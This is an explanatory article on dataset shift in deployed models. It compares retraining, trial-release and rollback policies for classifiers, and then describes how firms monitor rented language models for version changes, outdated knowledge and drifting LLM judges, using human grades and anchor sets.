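Dasari rejected three of five real datasets before the main experiment. One held 590,000 card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Between the earlier and later halves, 190 of its 428 features had shifted at the 0.1% significance level, yet the model showed no consistent loss of performance. A team that retrained whenever inputs changed would have done so without a reliable benefit. Monitoring errors with ADWIN, a drift detector, did not solve the problem either. Because fraud was so rare, the error rate was erratic, and in 51 of 54 trial configurations ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms before the drift was supposed to begin.

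This screening left two real datasets, both with a shift known to hurt the model, so the main results probably overstate the value of retraining in a typical stream. The model was a linear classifier, and a large neural network may respond differently to small updates. Above all, every label arrived immediately. A hospital that waits 30 days for an outcome can't update its model after each patient, and its error alarms would come a month late.

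### How retraining can do harm

Retraining can make a model worse if the latest data is faulty. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) defines a batch of data as corrupted if a model retrained on it performs worse in the next period. Retraining on the hospital's faulty heart-rate records, for example, would do harm as soon as someone repaired the lookup software. Cost rules, however, usually assume that a new model is better than the old one. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives a newly trained model no staleness cost because it was trained on the latest data.

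Retraining may not be worth its cost if the change is temporary. Suppose an outbreak lasts 10 days, and the old model's errors cost $500 a day during it. A new model costs $1,000 and takes seven days to train and approve, so it saves $1,500 over the last three days, a net gain of $500. When the outbreak ends, the new model becomes outdated. If its errors also cost $500 a day, using it for one day after the outbreak cancels the gain.

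Katz points out that when a team waits for evidence to build up, a brief shift will often reverse before it reaches the threshold. But waiting also delays the response to a lasting shift.

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces because it has learned from too few cases. On Dasari's loan records, a model that received small updates but was never fully retrained was 71.5% accurate, against 70.2% with scheduled retraining. Each full retrain used a small sample of recent loans and temporarily discarded what the model had learned from older ones. In medicine, recent labels can also be misleading if doctors acted on the old model's warnings and changed the outcomes.

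### Trial release

Software companies limit the damage from a bad update with a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. A small share of users gets the new version, and the rest keep the old one as a control. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives 5% of the traffic, it adds 1 percentage point to the overall failure rate. The team can then roll back to the old version before most users notice.

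Google calls it risky to replace the old model completely and compare performance before and after, because something else may have changed in between. The risk is greater after a dataset shift, when the cases are known to be changing. Both models therefore need to be tested on cases from the same period.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, adapt the method to retrained models. The new model first receives 20% of cases, until 300 of them have labels. If it does well enough, it receives all cases until another 600 have labels, while the old model continues to make predictions in the background. The final comparison uses only the cases that exactly one model got right:

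z = (new model's wins − old model's wins) / √(all such cases).

The new model stays in use if z is at least 1. If it wins 35 such cases and the old model wins 25, z is 10/√60, or 1.3, so it stays. If it wins 33 and the old model wins 27, z is 0.8 and the old model is restored. This standard is lenient, since a new model that is only as good as the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

Trial release is much slower for risk scores than for websites because a prediction can't be checked until the patient's outcome is known, whereas a failed web request is visible at once. With the study's label delay of 800 cases, it takes about 6,390 cases to get from the start of a drift to the end of the trial, or about 320 days at 20 patients a day. A hospital would have to accept a smaller trial and more uncertainty, or first run the new model on all patients without using its scores in their care.

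Rollback also requires a working model to return to. An engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described keeping a second model available and switching to it until someone fixed the main one.

### Adding alerts and rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues combined these safeguards in a policy that retrains only if a detector signals a change, at least 70% of the training window has labels, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. If the detector signals a change but another condition fails, the policy alerts a person and keeps the current model. It rolls back a new model that fails its trial, and if the inputs look corrupted, it normally waits until they are clean before checking again whether to retrain.

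The test used 13 data streams, eight real and five made by adding drift or faults to real data. It compared the policy with six others, including doing nothing, retraining on a schedule, retraining at every detector signal, and a version that weighed the expected gain from a retrain against its cost. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus the total cost of its actions, measured in errors.

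The results contradicted the main hypothesis that the combined policy would never be meaningfully worse than simpler ones, and would be much better when labels were scarce, retraining was expensive or inputs were corrupted. When a retrain counted as much as one error, scheduled or detector-triggered retraining had or tied for the best score on every stream.

That penalty is very low. Sadeghian and colleagues had planned to test penalties of up to five errors per retrain, but later concluded that this range was badly centred. At higher penalties, the combined policy beat scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing on four streams.

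| Stream | Cost of one retrain, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with a temporary fault and then drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover types, with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with added abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, needless retrains are too cheap to justify the extra checks, and above it, doing nothing is better. If a retrain costs $1,000 and an error costs $5, a retrain costs as much as 200 errors, which falls within three of the four ranges. If an error costs $100, a retrain costs as much as 10 errors, and at least one of the simpler retraining policies does better on all four streams.

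These ranges come from only two original datasets and leave out the rival policy that took the retraining penalty into account, so they are not general guidelines. At a penalty of 100 errors per retrain, the combined policy beat that rival on five of the 13 streams. With another type of classifier, the combined policy also lost to detector-triggered retraining on the electricity stream with the temporary fault, at a penalty within the table's range.

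When Sadeghian and colleagues removed the trial, and with it any chance of a rollback, the policy's score rose on 11 of 13 streams, with each retrain counted as one error. The trial had rejected many models that would have been improvements. When they added a trial to detector-triggered retraining, the largest temporary fall in accuracy became smaller on only six streams.

The combined policy also did badly in the test of subtle data corruption. On 539,383 flight records, it scored about 25,800 points below detector-triggered retraining, although in 22 of 30 runs it rolled back at least one model after the corruption began. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute the gap to the policy's smaller training samples and the type of classifier. The corruption also lasted until the end of the stream, so a model that had learned from faulty data kept receiving the same kind of data. The experiment therefore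 couldn't measure the harm such a model does once someone repairs the fault.

The scores count every error equally, which suits some applications better than others. A shop may accept an occasional bad model if frequent retraining gives better forecasts over the year. A hospital has more reason to run a trial, since a new model that misses many patients who need intensive care could do serious harm before the errors show up in the yearly average.

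## How are language models monitored for shift?

A hospital's risk score does one job, and its developers know which records they trained it on. Many firms now also use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can summarise, translate or answer questions without separate training for each task. Most of these firms rent the model from a supplier and send it requests over the internet.

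### What the 2012 definitions take for granted

The 2012 definition compares the data in training with the data in use, so a team needs to know something about the training data. Suppliers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 for openness and reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, with training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. (The 2025 edition added new questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall.)

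The definition also assumes a fixed task and one correct label for each case. Many requests to a language model have several acceptable answers, so whether performance has changed can depend on the grading rule. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an instruction-following test. The newer model scored 3.9 percentage points lower under strict grading but only 0.04 points lower under a looser rule that ignored surface formatting.

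The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the categories of covariate, label and concept shift to language models. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), Kellogg, Ye and colleagues object that a general model was never trained for a particular hospital's patients, so there was no initial match between its training data and those patients that could be lost. They recommend monitoring abilities that several tasks share instead of monitoring each task separately. In their example, a model occasionally omits information from three kinds of medical summary, and only pooling the errors reveals that overlong input is the cause. However, pooling can hide a fault that affects only one task.

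### One task and a reference set

The objection is much weaker when a firm uses the model for one job. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer questions about returns, and staff have graded its answers to 1,000 past requests. The shop can compare new requests and grades with those, whatever data the supplier trained the model on. The graded requests replace the training data in the definition of shift.

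*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title. A judge, a language model that grades another model's output, passes or rejects each explanation. The team began with about 900 explanations graded by people and added about 300 a week during tests.

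People had failed about 54% of the original 900 explanations, although failures are far rarer in normal output. The team chose this balance to get enough bad examples to learn from, which deliberately introduced a prior probability shift. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of bad explanations and passes 90% of good ones. If half the explanations are bad, 90% of its rejections are correct, but if only 5% are bad, just 32% of its rejections are correct. A firm therefore needs a random sample of current output to learn how often its system fails.

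### Three changes that can look alike

If the shop's answers get worse, there are at least three possible causes.

| Change | Requests, P(x) | Right answers, P(y given x) | Model | Dataset shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of request | change | same | same | yes, covariate |
| Facts have changed | same | change | same | yes, concept |
| New model version | same | same | changes | no |

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used real requests that people sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They trained one copy of a small model on earlier requests and another on data that included the later period, then had GPT-4o compare the two copies' answers to later requests. The copy trained only on earlier requests lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Two equally good copies would each have lost about 41%, so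 the effect of time was small. A copy trained on requests from a different group of users or a different place lost about 88% and won only 1% or 2%. The paper's headline "73% average loss" is the average share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy.

The size of the shift predicted the harm poorly. A change of user group did far more damage than a change of period, even though requests from different user groups were more alike (0.61 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1) than requests from different periods (0.54). The gap between copies of the same model, 88% to 2%, is also surprisingly wide, and other researchers should try to reproduce it.

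*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about office holders, football coaches and company owners. One model named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. Methods based on a model's confidence or consistency were close to chance at detecting which facts had changed since training, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. A classifier using the network's internal activity reached 0.80 to 0.93, but a firm that rents a closed model usually can't see that activity.

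The type of shift depends on how the customer words the question, though the remedy is the same either way. "Who coaches the team?" now has a different correct answer, which is concept shift. The answer to "Who coached the team in 2026?" doesn't change, but the training data couldn't have contained it, so strictly this is covariate shift.

*RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o was 70% accurate at checking claims from before 2024 and 49% accurate on a later set. The later claims may also have been harder, so outdated knowledge may not account for the whole difference. If a supplier doesn't say when a model's knowledge ends, *LLMLagBench* (2025) can estimate the date by finding where accuracy drops across 1,713 questions about news events with known dates.

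When the supplier replaces the model, its answers may change even though the requests and the right answers stay the same. A shop that recorded only grades could mistake this for concept shift, because the same requests would start to get different grades. To tell the two apart, it can run both versions on the same reference requests and grade the answers by the same rules.

An average score can hide questions on which a newer model does worse. Xu and Wu put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each, and counted a question as changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and chance was an unlikely explanation. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 6% of the problems and reliably better on 17%. Repetition matters because answers vary between attempts. An earlier study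 of small models, which Xu and Wu cite, found that asking each question once missed 42% of the real changes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested shortcuts for predicting which answers would get worse, such as using the model's confidence, but none worked across all tasks and updates.

Suppliers don't always announce when they change a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 models offered through APIs every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. Their test sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next pieces of text. It flags a change when the average probabilities move by more than chance would explain. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 or more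 for the older methods they tried. The test doesn't show whether answers got worse, and only 23% of the models on one large marketplace supply the probabilities it needs.

### Correcting a judge with a few human grades

People can read only a small share of a system's answers. A judge model can read them all, but it makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses both:

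1. The judge grades a large batch of answers that nobody has checked. Suppose it finds errors in 8%.
2. People grade a small random sample, and the judge grades the same answers. People find errors in 11% and the judge in 7%.
3. The monitor adds the difference of 4 points to the judge's 8%, which gives an estimate of 12%.
4. It repeats this in every round, averages the results, and raises an alarm once a time-uniform lower bound on the average error rate passes the allowed limit.

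Using the judge can make the estimate more precise. With 200 human grades alone, the standard error of the 11% is 2.2 percentage points. If six of every seven errors the judge reports are real, and it also grades 4,000 other answers, the standard error of the 12% is about 1.8 points. It would take about 315 human grades to match that without the judge. But if the judge's verdicts were unrelated to people's, the standard error would rise to 2.9 points, and the shop would get a more precise estimate from the human grades alone.

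The method therefore gives the judge a weight η:

estimate = η × 8% + (11% − η × 7%).

The estimate is 12% at full weight, 11.5% at half weight, and 11%, the human figure, at zero weight. All three are right on average, provided the monitor sets the weight before it receives the round's data. Zhang and colleagues set the weight from recent rounds, making it higher when the judge's errors track people's more closely. Their method doesn't assume anything about how good the judge is, but it requires people to grade a new random sample of answers in every round. The correction would be wrong if staff graded only the answers that customers complained about.

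In the paper's language-model test, a small model answered exam-style questions, which became harder from step 200. Each step had one question with a known answer and 15 without. The judge answered the questions itself, and the monitor counted an error whenever the small model disagreed with it. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Using the known answers alone, the monitor raised the alarm at step 530, 250 steps late. Adding the judge brought the alarm forward by only about 30 steps, to about step 500. With the weight adjusted as above, better judges led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with GPT-4.1. The shop's open-ended answers would be a harder test, because two members of staff may grade the same answer differently.

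### When the judge itself drifts

The language models used as judges also come from outside suppliers, who replace them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied judges that rate search results. After one upgrade between Gemini models, the new judge got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the old one had got right.

New human grades protect the estimate from such a change. Suppose the judge becomes lenient and finds errors in 5% of all answers and 4% of the sample, while people still find errors in 11% of the sample. The correction grows from 4 points to 7, and the estimate stays at 12%. A shop that measured the correction once and kept using it would report 9%.

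Many firms have no such correction and treat the judge's scores as correct. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, adds a set of anchors, which are old answers with fixed human grades. The current judge regrades them at regular intervals. Changes in the product or its customers can't alter these answers, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge has changed.

Li used 200 anchors and regraded one for every five new answers. When a different Gemini model replaced the judge without notice, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. A stricter grading prompt made the product look worse, and with the best settings the monitor correctly attributed this to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. With only 50 anchors, regraded a quarter as often, the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the product. A common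 alternative, an ordinary test repeated on a moving window, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

When the share of first drafts that pass drops and stays low, Netflix's team takes it as a sign that the model writing the explanations has got worse. A stricter judge would cause the same drop, so the team would need anchors or new human grades to be sure.

However, anchors can miss a decline in a judge's agreement with people. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that this agreement can fall even when the judge hasn't changed, because the cases it grades have. A judge that grades answers about returns well may grade answers about customs duty poorly, and old anchors about returns would not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires human grades of current answers, so a firm that relies on a judge needs both these grades and anchors.

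### What developers can change

Developers who rent a model often can't retrain it, but they can change what surrounds it. Kellogg and colleagues suggest changing the prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request), the connected tools and the retrieved documents before changing the model. Retrieval, which means looking up relevant texts and adding them to the request, is the natural remedy for changed facts. For new kinds of request, the shop might add examples to the prompt or fine-tune the model (train it further on the shop's own cases). It could also narrow the task and pass questions about customs duty to staff. If a new version is worse, the shop can stay on the old one for a while, but suppliers retire models on a schedule.

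Any of these changes can break something that worked. *PromptOps* warns that a prompt revision that fixes known failures may cause new ones elsewhere. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects recent shift. It also suggests counting how often the system's type of response changes, such as from answering to refusing. That count would miss a right answer replaced by a wrong one, so the shop must also grade the content.

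In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose setting a separate minimum pass rate for each kind of risk and blocking any update that misses one until someone reviews it. In their example, code that uses a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, and structured data must be in the right format every time. Their trial used only 25 prompts, run three to five times each. That is too few to enforce such standards, since a model could pass 25 different prompts and still have a true failure rate of 11%.

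For the hospital's risk score, retraining was routine and adding a feature counted as redesign. With a rented language model, retraining can be the harder of the two. The shop can add a document in minutes, which gives the model new information much as a new feature would, while fine-tuning takes more data and work. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) treats a system's behaviour as the joint product of its code, data, model, prompt and computing environment, and defines the system's requirement as a graded evaluation set with a threshold for each measure. On this view, a team can replace any component and keep the same design if the system still passes. Redesign then means changing the task, the grading rules or the reference set.

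Even a small edit may require that kind of change. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, replacing one document may correct the model's answers, but every reference answer that mentions 30 days will be wrong. Until staff revise them, the monitor will count correct answers as errors.
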